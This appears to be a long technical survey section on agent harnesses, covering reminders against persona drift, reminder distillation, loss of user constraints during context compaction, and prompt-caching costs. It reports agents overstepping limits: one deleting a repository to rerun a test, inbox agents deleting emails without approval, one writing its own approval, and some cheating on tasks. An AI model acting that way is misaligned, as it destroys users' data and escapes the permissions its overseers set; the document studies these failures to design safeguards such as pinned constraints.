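Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, found no evidence in 1,200 conversations that a reminder works best when the harness sends it as soon as the agent starts to drift. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, so the persona had largely disappeared.

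Some agents got reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24. Others got one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. The timing method made no significant overall difference, even though the second usually sent more reminders, typically four or five. Leins and colleagues suggest that score-triggered reminders always come late, because they are sent only after the drift they are meant to prevent has occurred.

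The reminder's content mattered more. Repeating the whole persona slowed the decline by 35 to 38 percent, compared with 22 to 27 percent for two sentences telling the model to remember its system prompt. The best method, in which a monitor model identified which behaviours had faded and wrote a specific correction, slowed it by 87 percent. This figure overstates the benefit, because the monitor could see the scores on each item of the questionnaire that the researchers then used to measure success. But the advantage of specific corrections is consistent with OpenDev's experience that telling an agent to reread a file works better than telling it to try again.

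The effect didn't last long. Each reminder was visible for only one reply, and the average score barely changed over four-turn stretches that included a reminder. It fell by about five points over stretches without one, although these include the early decline before any reminders. Sending five reminders on a fixed schedule instead of three helped slightly.

The best interval also depends on the model. *Omni-Life* (2026) tested assistants that watch a video and respond when a specified event happens. Repeating the task every second or every five seconds helped four of the five models catch more events, but the better interval varied among those four, and Qwen3.5 Flash didn't improve. Repeating the full task worked better than a general reminder to continue, though for Qwen the difference was a single event. Some of the improvement may come from receiving a new message, which can prompt a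 model to respond whatever it says, rather than from restating the task.

Another option is to let a second model decide when to send a reminder. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory agent that reads the recent steps at regular intervals and keeps notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts. Each time, it either writes a reminder for the next call or adds nothing. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6 to 45.9 percent on Terminal-Bench and from 55.0 to 61.8 percent on τ²-bench. Choosing when to send a reminder also worked better than always sending one.

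Part of that gain may come from a stronger model helping a weaker one. When Opus 4.6 did the tasks itself, the memory agent added only about 2.5 points on each benchmark.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) reports no measurable effect from constant repetition. The harness added a helper agent's latest finding to every request sent to a coding agent running Gemma 4 31B. The agent solved 47 of 98 tasks with this reminder and 48 without it. The repeated text was a finding rather than a rule, so the result is only indirect evidence about instructions. Running the same task twice changed the outcome about one time in five, which is a good reason to distrust small gains from single runs.

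A harness can send reminders both on a schedule and in response to events. The harness in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) sends the agent the elapsed time at 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent of its time allowance. It also sends a message when processor use is below 50 percent, with a five-minute wait between these messages to avoid crowding the session.

### How reminders can do harm

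The simplest drawback of repeating instructions is that it lengthens the context. If a harness restates a 1,000-token prompt at each of 40 steps and leaves the copies in the history, it adds 40,000 tokens for the model to read. A 30-token reminder every ten steps adds 120 tokens over the same 40 steps. Reminders can also shorten an agent's output. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents with reminders wrote 14 to 25 percent fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench and 7 to 10 percent fewer on SWE-bench.

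A more serious risk is that the agent concentrates on the reminder at the expense of the job. In the same study, an initial instruction to verify the work led Qwen3.7-Max to delete a repository so that it could run another test. The deletion removed a script the task needed, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction. Mittal reports that o4-mini's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 93 percent when it solved one problem at a time to 27 percent when it solved three together and also had a prominent formatting rule. Because the number of problems changed too, this comparison does not isolate the rule's effect. With five problems and a formatting rule, accuracy was 54 percent.

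Reminders can also continue after the instruction they repeat has been withdrawn, and models already have some trouble dropping old rules. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B still acted on withdrawn constraints in 11 percent of the turns after a change. Asking it to list the current constraints before answering made this worse, and its lists matched the true state only 0.3 percent of the time. Repeating a withdrawn rule would presumably add to the problem, so software, rather than a model like this one, should track which rules still apply.

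One-time instructions need an end point too. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that stores tasks for later and deletes each one-time task after acting on it. Without this deletion, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 produced more false alarms. For the same reason, a reminder that is removed from the context after one call is safer than one that stays in the history.

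### Training models to need fewer reminders

Reminders at run time use up context and tie the agent to the harness that writes them. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, use reminders only during training. Their method is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match the outputs of a teacher. It works like this:

1. The student attempts a coding task without reminders, and a program tests the result.
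2. If the attempt passes, training makes the student more likely to repeat what it did.
3. If it fails, software writes reminders from the record. A global reminder turns the test failures into advice for the whole attempt. Local reminders each point to a tool result that the student ignored or misread, and apply only to the next action.
4. The teacher, a copy of the same model, reads the failed attempt with the reminders inserted. It doesn't redo the task. At each token, it calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.
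5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the student still sees no reminders.

The last step reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Dongre and colleagues used for drift:

D = Σ p_S(v) · ln(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v. Suppose the next token decides whether the agent edits another file or reads an error message. If the student gives these options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8, D is about 0.83. Each term is weighted by the student's own probability, so training concentrates on choices that the student favours and the teacher, having read the reminder, does not.

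Before this, the model trained on 8,000 successful coding runs and 2,000 examples of following reminders. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved on three versions of SWE-bench, always without reminders.

| Stage | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.6 | 44.4 |
| After training on coding runs | 39.3 | 47.9 |
| After training on reminder examples | 41.6 | 50.5 |
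| After reminder distillation | 47.9 | 55.9 |

On 200 separate tasks, the original 4B model made 446 process errors, such as ignoring a tool's error message, and the model made 222 after all the training.

Live reminders helped the original 4B model less, raising its average from 36.6 to 39.2 percent. The model corrected or avoided the relevant error after only 46 percent of reminders. After training on the reminder examples, that rate rose to 77 percent, and live reminders then added 4.9 points, which would put the average at about 46.5 percent. The fully trained student scored slightly higher than that without reminders.

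It isn't clear how much of the final gain comes from the reminders, because the last stage also trained the student on its own successes, and the main comparisons don't include a version of that stage without the reminders. Both models are also small. This training can teach general habits, such as reading error messages, but a rule specific to one customer, such as a ban on writes to production, still has to be in the prompt, and the model has to follow it.

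Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training to address that problem. Without this training, over half of the coding tasks in reinforcement learning earned no reward because the model had broken a constraint in its system message before its code was considered. Poolside therefore generated extra requirements for each task, such as limits on tools or output format, and added them to the system message. It then trained the Laguna models on examples of agents that solved the task while meeting the requirements.

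To measure progress, Poolside added similar requirements to SWE-bench Verified and had a judge model score each one separately. Both adherence and the share of tasks solved improved, but the report gives no figures for either.

Other developers train models to handle instructions that must last or change over a conversation. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes conversations in which the user challenges the system prompt and the model must keep following it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds conditional rules and rules that replace earlier ones. *When Instructions Change* (2026) comes closest to reminder distillation. A model writes training examples with the help of a hint about which instructions are still in force, and a new model then trains on those examples without the hint.

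Poolside also trained on runs from other harnesses, such as OpenHands and OpenCode, and deliberately kept their reminder systems in the data. If other developers do the same, a model's response to a reminder may depend on which harnesses it was trained on and which role they used for reminders. That could be one reason the best placement varies so much between models.

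## What happens to instructions when the history is summarised

Most of the experiments so far kept the whole session in the model's input, so the model could always read the original instruction. In a longer session the harness has to compact the history, and an instruction can then disappear from the input.

### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how Codex compacts a session. Most popular agents follow much the same steps:

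1. The harness counts the tokens in use and starts compaction when they pass a threshold somewhat below the context window. In Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, the default is 90 percent of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.
2. It sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a fixed request for a summary.
3. It builds a new input from the system prompt, the summary and sometimes the last few messages, word for word.
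4. The agent carries on from that input. The next compaction summarises this summary along with whatever has happened since.

The harness usually keeps the full history on disk, but rereading it for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarising 800,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, give an exact formula for the new input. Before compaction, the input is (s, u, z₁, …, z_t), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's original request, and each z is one step of the agent's work. Afterwards it is

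s + summary + (z_{t−1}, z_t)

Summarisation leaves the system prompt and the last two steps unchanged but removes the user's original request. The model therefore still sees a rule from that request only if the summary includes it.

Claude Code has more exceptions, which Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists:

| Instruction | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main directory | The harness reads it from disk again |
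| CLAUDE.md in lower directories, and rules for particular files | Gone until the agent opens a matching file |
| Skills that the agent has used | Restored, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total |
| Hooks | Unaffected, because they run as code |
| Anything else the user typed | Whatever the summary includes |

Rules for particular files are a simple kind of prompt assembly, since the harness adds them only when they apply. But it adds them to the history, so compaction removes them with everything else. Anthropic advises developers to move any rule that must persist after compaction into the main CLAUDE.md.

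Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes options that let developers keep recent turns word for word and replace the default summary prompt. OpenAI's server-side compaction returns an encrypted item, so developers can't inspect it to see which rules it contains.

### An instruction that is no longer there

Losing an instruction when the history is summarised is different from drift, because the instruction is no longer in the input and extra attention can't recover it. Summarising may even reduce dilution of the instructions that remain.

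In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) separated the two effects using the model GLM-5.1. The model never broke a company policy that was visible in a history of 5,900 tokens. When Chen replaced the history with a summary that left the policy out, the model broke the policy 60 percent of the time. Adding the policy back to the same summary reduced violations to zero.

A summary can leave out something important because the model writes it before the next request arrives. Tirmazi and colleagues express this as

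answer = Int(Cond(X), q)

where X is the history, Cond(X) is a summary of limited length, q is a later request, and Int is the model that answers it. Cond has no access to q, so it has to guess what q will need. A second compaction starts from Cond(X), not X, and can only lose more.

A summary usually has enough room to keep the rules. The policies in Chen's tests take up about 47 tokens, and summaries often run to several hundred. Space does matter when the limit is very tight. In the same tests, cutting the summary from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7 to 28 percent.

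Summaries can also change an instruction. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, describe an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. Such distortions are uncommon, and about 90 percent of the failures in the paper's tests came from omissions.

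### Deleted emails

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent does after a summary drops a rule. They modelled the test on an incident in early 2026, when an assistant called OpenClaw reportedly began deleting a Meta employee's emails after compaction.

Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had tools to list, read and delete the 460 emails in a mailbox. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

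The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. When the user's first message after compaction restated the rule, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them. The agent also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent deleted ten emails.

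The sample is smaller than it looks, because the researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 summaries in five ways. Only five different summaries kept the rule. Still, a rise from 0 to 30 is hard to put down to chance, and the result fits Chen's experiment with GLM-5.1.

### How often summaries keep a constraint

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues built ConPACT, a test suite with 15 constraints, such as giving measurements in metric units or drafting emails without sending them. In the main test, they added one constraint to the first user message of a long history, compacted the history, and used GPT-5.4 to check whether the constraint was still there. A person checked 50 of the results and agreed with GPT-5.4 on all of them.

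On average, only 17 percent of the constraints survived. That average includes two programs that don't write summaries, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that deletes uninformative words. Both lost nearly every constraint, and without them the average is about 23 percent.

The results behind the average also vary widely. The table gives the percentage of constraints that each summariser kept. The histories were about 220,000 tokens long for GPT-5.4-mini and 100,000 for the others. The Anthropic request is a general one for anything helpful, while the request from Pi, an open-source coding agent, has a heading for constraints and preferences.

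| Summariser | Request | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 54 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi | 88 | 98 | 7 |

The Pi heading helped a lot with tool use and research but not with chat. The chat histories are rather artificial, because each one joins about 128 separate conversations. A summariser could easily treat a constraint from the first conversation as no longer in force, even though it began with "For the rest of this session".

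The methods did not do much better with real constraints. The researchers also took 126 constraints from GitHub issues, together with the coding sessions that resolved those issues, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints.

Longer histories made the loss worse. In the tool-use sessions, the best summarisers kept about 90 percent of constraints from 10,000 tokens of history, but a much smaller share from 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so they had less room for each part of a longer history. Compacting earlier might preserve more constraints each time, but it would also mean compacting more often. Wang and colleagues didn't test that trade-off over a whole session.

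Summaries kept later constraints more often than earlier ones. With the Pi request and tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent of constraints from the first user message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last. This is unfortunate because users tend to set the rules at the start.

Wording had a smaller effect. With the Anthropic request, gpt-oss-120b kept 9 percent of constraints stated plainly, 19 percent of those said to apply for the rest of the session, 22 percent of those that began "This is an important constraint", and 24 percent of those that used both phrases. Repeating the constraint in several messages also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

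### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the summary request telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. On the chat histories, this raised the share of surviving constraints from 1 to 25 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen3-30B.

Storing instructions separately worked much better than relying on the summariser to keep them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and judges whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If so, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the harness stores outside the history and puts after every summary. The list kept 94 percent of constraints in tool use, 95 percent in research and 90 percent in chat. Processing a history took 13 seconds at most.

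The researchers also checked whether gpt-oss-120b would follow the constraints. They gave it a request and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| What the model read | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46 | 49 | 51 |
| Full history with the constraint | 65 | 71 | 59 |
| Compacted history | 54 | 54 | 54 |
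| Compacted history and the list | 96 | 96 | 93 |

The model did much better with the list than with the full history. In the full history, the constraint appeared about 100,000 tokens before the question, while the list came just before the question. So much of the gain probably comes from restating the constraint late, not just from saving it.

The small model reads only the user's messages, so the list omits rules that arrive in a file or a tool's output. The update step adds constraints to the list but doesn't remove them, so a rule the user withdraws would stay in force unless the developer handled that separately. The survival figures also don't measure how often the small model mistakes a one-time instruction for a lasting one.

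### Frontier models on tasks that take hours

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on work that the agents did themselves. The agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs without seeing their source code, and trained small language models. All ran in the OpenCode harness, which compacted the history at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 5 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. At the highest threshold, each model averaged two or fewer.

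The extra compactions barely affected the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Each result comes from only a few tasks with two runs per setting, so the study could easily have missed small effects.

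The rules fared much worse than the scores. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the user's first message banned copying the original program and using the internet, and required an original implementation. Claude Sonnet 5 checked which of the three rules each summary still included, and its labels closely matched one researcher's on 110 summaries.

| Model | Average number of rules missing | Summaries missing all three |
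|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The request for a summary explicitly asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", but the first summary in a run was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, or about a third. By the tenth summary, the average had risen to 1.93. Some of this rise is probably because the GPT models compacted more often, and so produced more of the late summaries. But a missing rule is also hard to recover, because nothing restates it.

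This doesn't show that lost rules caused cheating. Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. The next summary kept 81 percent of the 269 constraints that users had set. It lost 6 percent of the specifications of what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

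The 81 percent is far above Wang's 17 percent. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and planted constraints that often had little to do with the surrounding work. In a real session, much of what users ask for is the work itself, which a summary has to describe for the agent to continue. The 17 percent figure is a better guide to the risk for a rule that is separate from the task, such as a ban on sending email.

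### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

In all three of Salle's benchmarks, the goal is fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent's work stays on disk. An agent that has forgotten what it built can read its own files, but it can't recover a ban on internet access that way, because following the ban leaves no trace in the code.

The scores also mostly measure the finished product, so a summary that loses the rules can score as well as one that keeps them.

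Training can have the same problem. Li and colleagues train models to write summaries by rewarding them when the agent completes its coding task, with no separate reward for the quality of the summary. This improves task scores, but it doesn't reward the model for keeping a rule in the summary if the task's tests don't check that rule.

### The same rule in different places

Chen's experiments used short, artificial sessions, but they tested the same rule in different places. Each session began with a policy, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by some ordinary work and then a request that would break the policy. The model had to respond with a single tool call, which a program checked.

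Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models. With the policy in the full history, no model broke it. After compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent when they had never seen a policy.

| Model | Violations with no policy | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
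| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |

Chen suggests that a bad summary can be worse than never stating the policy, and the first two rows seem to show this. But each figure comes from 27 runs, so the differences between those rows could be due to chance.

The loss mainly affected ordinary company policies, where violations rose by 50 points. They rose by only 6 points for requests such as revealing a customer's social security number, which models often refuse anyway. A developer who tests an agent only with obviously dangerous requests could miss the problem.

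The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. On the company policies, DeepSeek broke the rule 93 percent of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 13 percent when it worked from GLM's. GLM's violations rose from 7 to 53 percent when it used DeepSeek's summaries instead of its own. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large.

Chen then put the company policies in four different places and compacted the sessions of three models:

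| Where the policy was | Rise in violations |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User message | 50 points |
| Saved memory | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The harness copied the system message word for word and summarised everything else, so the result is evidence about the effect of where the harness stores a rule. It doesn't show that these models obey system messages more than user messages.

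The remedy Chen calls constraint pinning gives other rules the same protection. The harness stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models without making the agents too cautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the full history.

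### Why restating the rule worked better in one study

Restoring the rule eliminated violations in Chen's tests, but Wang's inbox agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The most likely reason is that Wang's agents had more chances to break the rule. Chen's agents made one tool call, while Wang's kept working through the mailbox, in some cases for another 100,000 tokens. If an agent had a 0.14 percent chance of breaking the rule at each of 100 independent steps, it would have about a 13 percent chance of breaking it at least once. A per-step risk that small would probably not have shown up in Chen's 189 runs with a pinned rule.

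The inbox rule was also harder to apply. An agent can check whether an address belongs to the company, but "don't act until I tell you to" requires it to know whether the user has given permission. In one failure, the agent wrote its own approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

The scripted message "Keep going" may have made this worse, because an agent that reads it beside a rule about waiting for permission could take it as the permission, especially if the summary describes the job as deleting emails. The studies also used different models, so none of these explanations is certain.

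### Keeping constraints outside the history

A constraint that has to last should be stored where compaction won't rewrite it. A static prompt in the system role meets this condition, as does a project file that the harness rereads from disk, but the same text in an ordinary user message does not. An assembled prompt meets it if the software rebuilds the rules from its own store after compaction, but not if it adds a rule to the history only once.

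Neither design automatically protects a rule the operator introduces during the session. Suppose the operator types "leave the invoices table alone" at step 12 of the database migration, and the harness compacts the history at step 25. The static prompt doesn't contain this rule, and the assembled prompt contains it only if something copied it into the rule store when the operator typed it.

A list like Wang's is one way to do this. Another is to keep every user message word for word, as the compaction method TC does. The messages should take up little space when an agent works mostly alone, since each of Wang's research histories had one user message in about 100,000 tokens. The method would save less space in a long chat.

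In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) tested TC, a method they designed, on one coding session with Qwen3.8-27B. The agent had settled on a plan just before compaction. Over 35 runs with each method, it stuck to the plan about twice as often with TC as with an ordinary summary. This is only indirect support for keeping user messages, because TC also keeps the agent's own messages and the test concerned a plan rather than a rule.

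The harness could also check a summary before using it. Slipstream lets the agent continue with the full history while another model writes the summary. It then checks that the summary contains what the agent used in the meantime. This raised task accuracy by up to 8.8 points with two open models. But the check covered only about two to four steps on average, so it could easily miss a rule about deletion that won't matter for another 20 steps.

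Approvals need the same protection as prohibitions. Woolford and Suzuki cite research in which summaries included permissions that nothing in the history supported, and agents then took unauthorised actions. In the migration, the harness should therefore record the operator's approval when it arrives and check that record before allowing a deletion, rather than rely on the summary.

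## What a changing prompt costs in computation

Rebuilding the prompt after a compaction can keep a rule in force, but rebuilding it at every step can make a session several times more expensive. Providers charge by the token and charge much less for opening text they have recently processed. A prompt that changes near the top loses most of this discount.

### Why one changed word matters

Before a model writes anything, it processes its whole input. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use when they attend to that token. With prompt caching, the provider saves these numbers after one call and loads them in the next.

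A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, but not on those after it. If the next input opens with the same 50,000 tokens, the model can reuse the keys and values it saved for all of them. Changing the first word makes the saved keys and values wrong for all the text that follows, even where the wording is identical, and the model has to process that text again.

Claude's input starts with the tool descriptions, then the system prompt, then the messages, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Changing the list of tools, as the dynamic agent in *Beyond IVR* does at each stage, therefore forces the model to reprocess the whole input.

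Saving text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price for Claude and for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most of these models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Caching doesn't change how the model generates its reply, so it affects cost and speed but not adherence.

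### The cost of 50 calls

Suppose an agent makes 50 calls with a 10,000-token system prompt, and its history grows by 2,000 tokens between calls. The first input has 10,000 tokens and the last has 108,000. The total is

50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,950,000 tokens

Without caching, the developer pays full price for all 2,950,000 input tokens, though only 108,000 are new and the other 2,842,000 repeat an earlier input. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the full price and writing to the cache is free, the developer pays the equivalent of about 392,000 full-price tokens. With the write charge, the equivalent is about 419,000, or 86 percent less than without caching.

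For n calls, a prompt of P tokens and h new tokens per call, the cost is

w(P + (n − 1)h) + r((n − 1)P + h(n − 1)(n − 2)/2)

where w is the price of writing to the cache and r the price of reading from it, both as multiples of the normal price.

Another design drops the transcript and sends a fresh 7,000-token context each time, containing the relevant rules, the task state and the latest results. Fifty such contexts total 350,000 tokens without caching. The table compares the cost of several designs at the three current read prices, expressed in thousands of tokens at the normal input price.

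| Design | Reads at 1/10 | Reads at 1/20 | Reads at 1/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, prompt never changes | 419 | 277 | 206 |
| Full history, prompt changes every ten calls | 686 | 556 | 490 |
| Full history, last line of the prompt changes every call | 2,512 | 2,487 | 2,475 |
| Full history, first line of the prompt changes every call | 2,950 | 2,950 | 2,950 |
| Fresh 7,000-token context, no caching | 350 | 350 | 350 |
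| Fresh 7,000-token context, first 5,000 tokens never change | 131 | 119 | 112 |

These figures assume that each call comes before the cache expires, that the harness saves only text it will reuse, and that every design needs the same number of calls. They leave out the model's output, which providers charge for separately.

Changing the first line at every call makes the input about seven times as expensive at the standard read price, and 14 times as expensive on Fable 5.2. Moving the changing line to the end of the system prompt barely helps, because the long history still comes after it. Changing the prompt only when a stage ends costs much less. Four changes in 50 calls raise the bill by about 64 percent at the standard read price.

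Short replaced contexts avoid most of this penalty. At the standard read price, an uncached fresh context is cheaper than the cached transcript. The larger discounts on newer models make the cached transcript cheaper, but the fresh context is cheapest at all three prices if most of it stays the same and comes first, so that it can be cached. Longer sessions also favor the fresh context, because the cost of rereading a transcript grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. After 200 calls on Fable 5.2, the cached transcript would cost the equivalent of 1.54 million tokens, compared with 1.4 million for uncached fresh contexts.

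A short context saves computation, but the saving may not be worthwhile if the context leaves out information the agent needs, as the retrieved memories did in the procurement tests.

OpenAI turns caching on by default, so on GPT-5.6 and later a completely new context incurs the write charge even if no later request reuses it. This raises the 350,000 to 437,500, unless the developer switches to the mode that caches only text they have marked.

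### When the cache expires

Cached text lasts five minutes by default on Claude, and each use restarts the five minutes. The default on OpenAI's newer models is at least 30 minutes. Both companies charge more to write text to the cache for longer periods. The price is twice the normal input price for an hour on Claude and 2.5 times the normal input price for 12 hours at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* warns that a slow tool call can outlast the cache. Waiting for a person can too. If an operator takes ten minutes to approve an action before call 40 in the example, a Claude agent with the default setting has to cache all 88,000 tokens again. At standard prices, that call costs the equivalent of 110,000 tokens instead of about 11,000. The extra cost is a reason to pay for the longer cache lifetime when work needs approvals, though not a good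 reason to remove them.

### Savings in real research sessions

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research questions that agents answer by searching the web. The agents had a 10,000-token system prompt, and each model ran 40 sessions under each caching strategy.

The researchers controlled the cache by inserting a random identifier that differed between requests. An identifier at the start of the system prompt prevented all reuse, much as a changing first line in an assembled prompt would. An identifier at the end allowed reuse of the system prompt alone. A third condition added further identifiers after each tool result, and a fourth had none, so the provider could reuse the whole input. The table gives the reductions for two of these strategies compared with no reuse.

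| Model | Cost, system prompt only | Cost, whole input | Wait for first token, system prompt only | Wait for first token, whole input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.4% | 79.3% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.5% | 77.8% | 22.9% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.9% | 47.8% | 30.9% | −8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.4% | 38.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% |

Caching saved less money with GPT-4o than with GPT-5.2, mainly because GPT-4o's cached tokens cost half the normal price, while GPT-5.2's cost a tenth. Caching the whole input also made the GPT-4o agent slower to start replying, which Lumer and colleagues attribute to saving tool results that would not be reused.

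They conclude that developers should cache the stable system prompt and treat the rest as changing content. This advice suits their sessions but not long ones. Caching can cut the cost of GPT-5.2's prompt by at most 90 percent, so a total saving of 81 percent means that the system prompt made up about nine tenths of the original bill, and there was very little history to save on. In the 50-call example, where history makes up most of the input, caching only the system prompt would save about 15 percent. According to OpenAI's current guide, reusing a growing history can save more than caching the initial instructions alone.

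### Caching errors in agent software

A developer can lose the discount without noticing. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw, OpenCode and Hermes. In 108 cases the defect raised no error. In most of these the agent kept working but cost more, while in 22 the caching worked but the software misreported it.

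Forty-one of the defects came from a prompt opening that changed between calls, or from a cache marker placed on text that changed. Some agents put the current time in the system prompt. Others rebuilt the prompt in a different order, or wrote out the same data with its fields rearranged, which keeps the meaning but no longer matches the cached text. In Hermes, one component reassembled the system prompt every turn and raised costs by about 75 percent.

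The fixes were usually small. PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, had started its system prompt with the time, down to a fraction of a second. Its developer replaced the time with the date, so the opening changed only once a day.

The study can't show how common these errors are, because it includes only defects that someone found and fixed. The researchers also built a detector, CacheLint, which found 32 more defects in 571 other projects. Developers had confirmed 21 of them by the time of the paper.

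CacheLint is least useful for assembled prompts. It examines one place in the code at a time, so it missed all 24 of the original defects that involved rebuilding the opening of the prompt or altering earlier history between turns. A developer has to compare consecutive inputs or watch how many tokens the provider reports as cached to catch those defects. Anthropic has a diagnostic tool that shows where two requests diverge.

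### How deployed agents keep the opening stable

Hermes now builds its system prompt in three layers, ordered from least to most frequently changed. Nous Research puts the agent's identity and general guidance first, project files second, and the list of skills, saved memories and the time last. Within the second layer, files that everyone on a project shares come before details of the current working copy, so sessions in different copies of the project can reuse the same opening of the prompt.

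If the list of skills changes mid-session, Hermes sends a one-time note about the difference with the user's next message and waits until the next compaction to update the list in the prompt. It handles a move from the desktop app to the terminal in a similar way. Compaction is a sensible time to rebuild the prompt because it replaces the history anyway, so the old cache would be of little use.

Claude Code also avoids editing the start of the prompt. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* recommends sending updates in the next message instead. The team had earlier broken the cache by including a detailed timestamp and listing tools in random order. If a plug-in change would force the model to reread the whole conversation, Claude Code normally delays the change until the user insists.

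The drawback is that some changes take effect late. According to the Claude Code version of Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, an edit to the project's main CLAUDE.md reaches the model only after the user clears or compacts the conversation, or restarts the program. A developer who edits that file mid-session to ban writes to production should therefore also type the ban into the conversation.

Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI by default places a request's instructions field after the conversation, so software can change the field between turns without invalidating the cached text. But OpenAI charges full price for the field on every call, even if it never changes. Over 50 calls, a 10,000-token static prompt in that field would cost as much as 500,000 full-price tokens, compared with 37,000 if it were in a cached message at the start.

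### Whether the cheapest place is also the best

Caching saves the most computation when new text goes at the end of the input, which is also where two Qwen models followed directives best in the procurement tests. Rewriting the system prompt takes more computation, and it didn't always change an agent's goal in Menon's tests.

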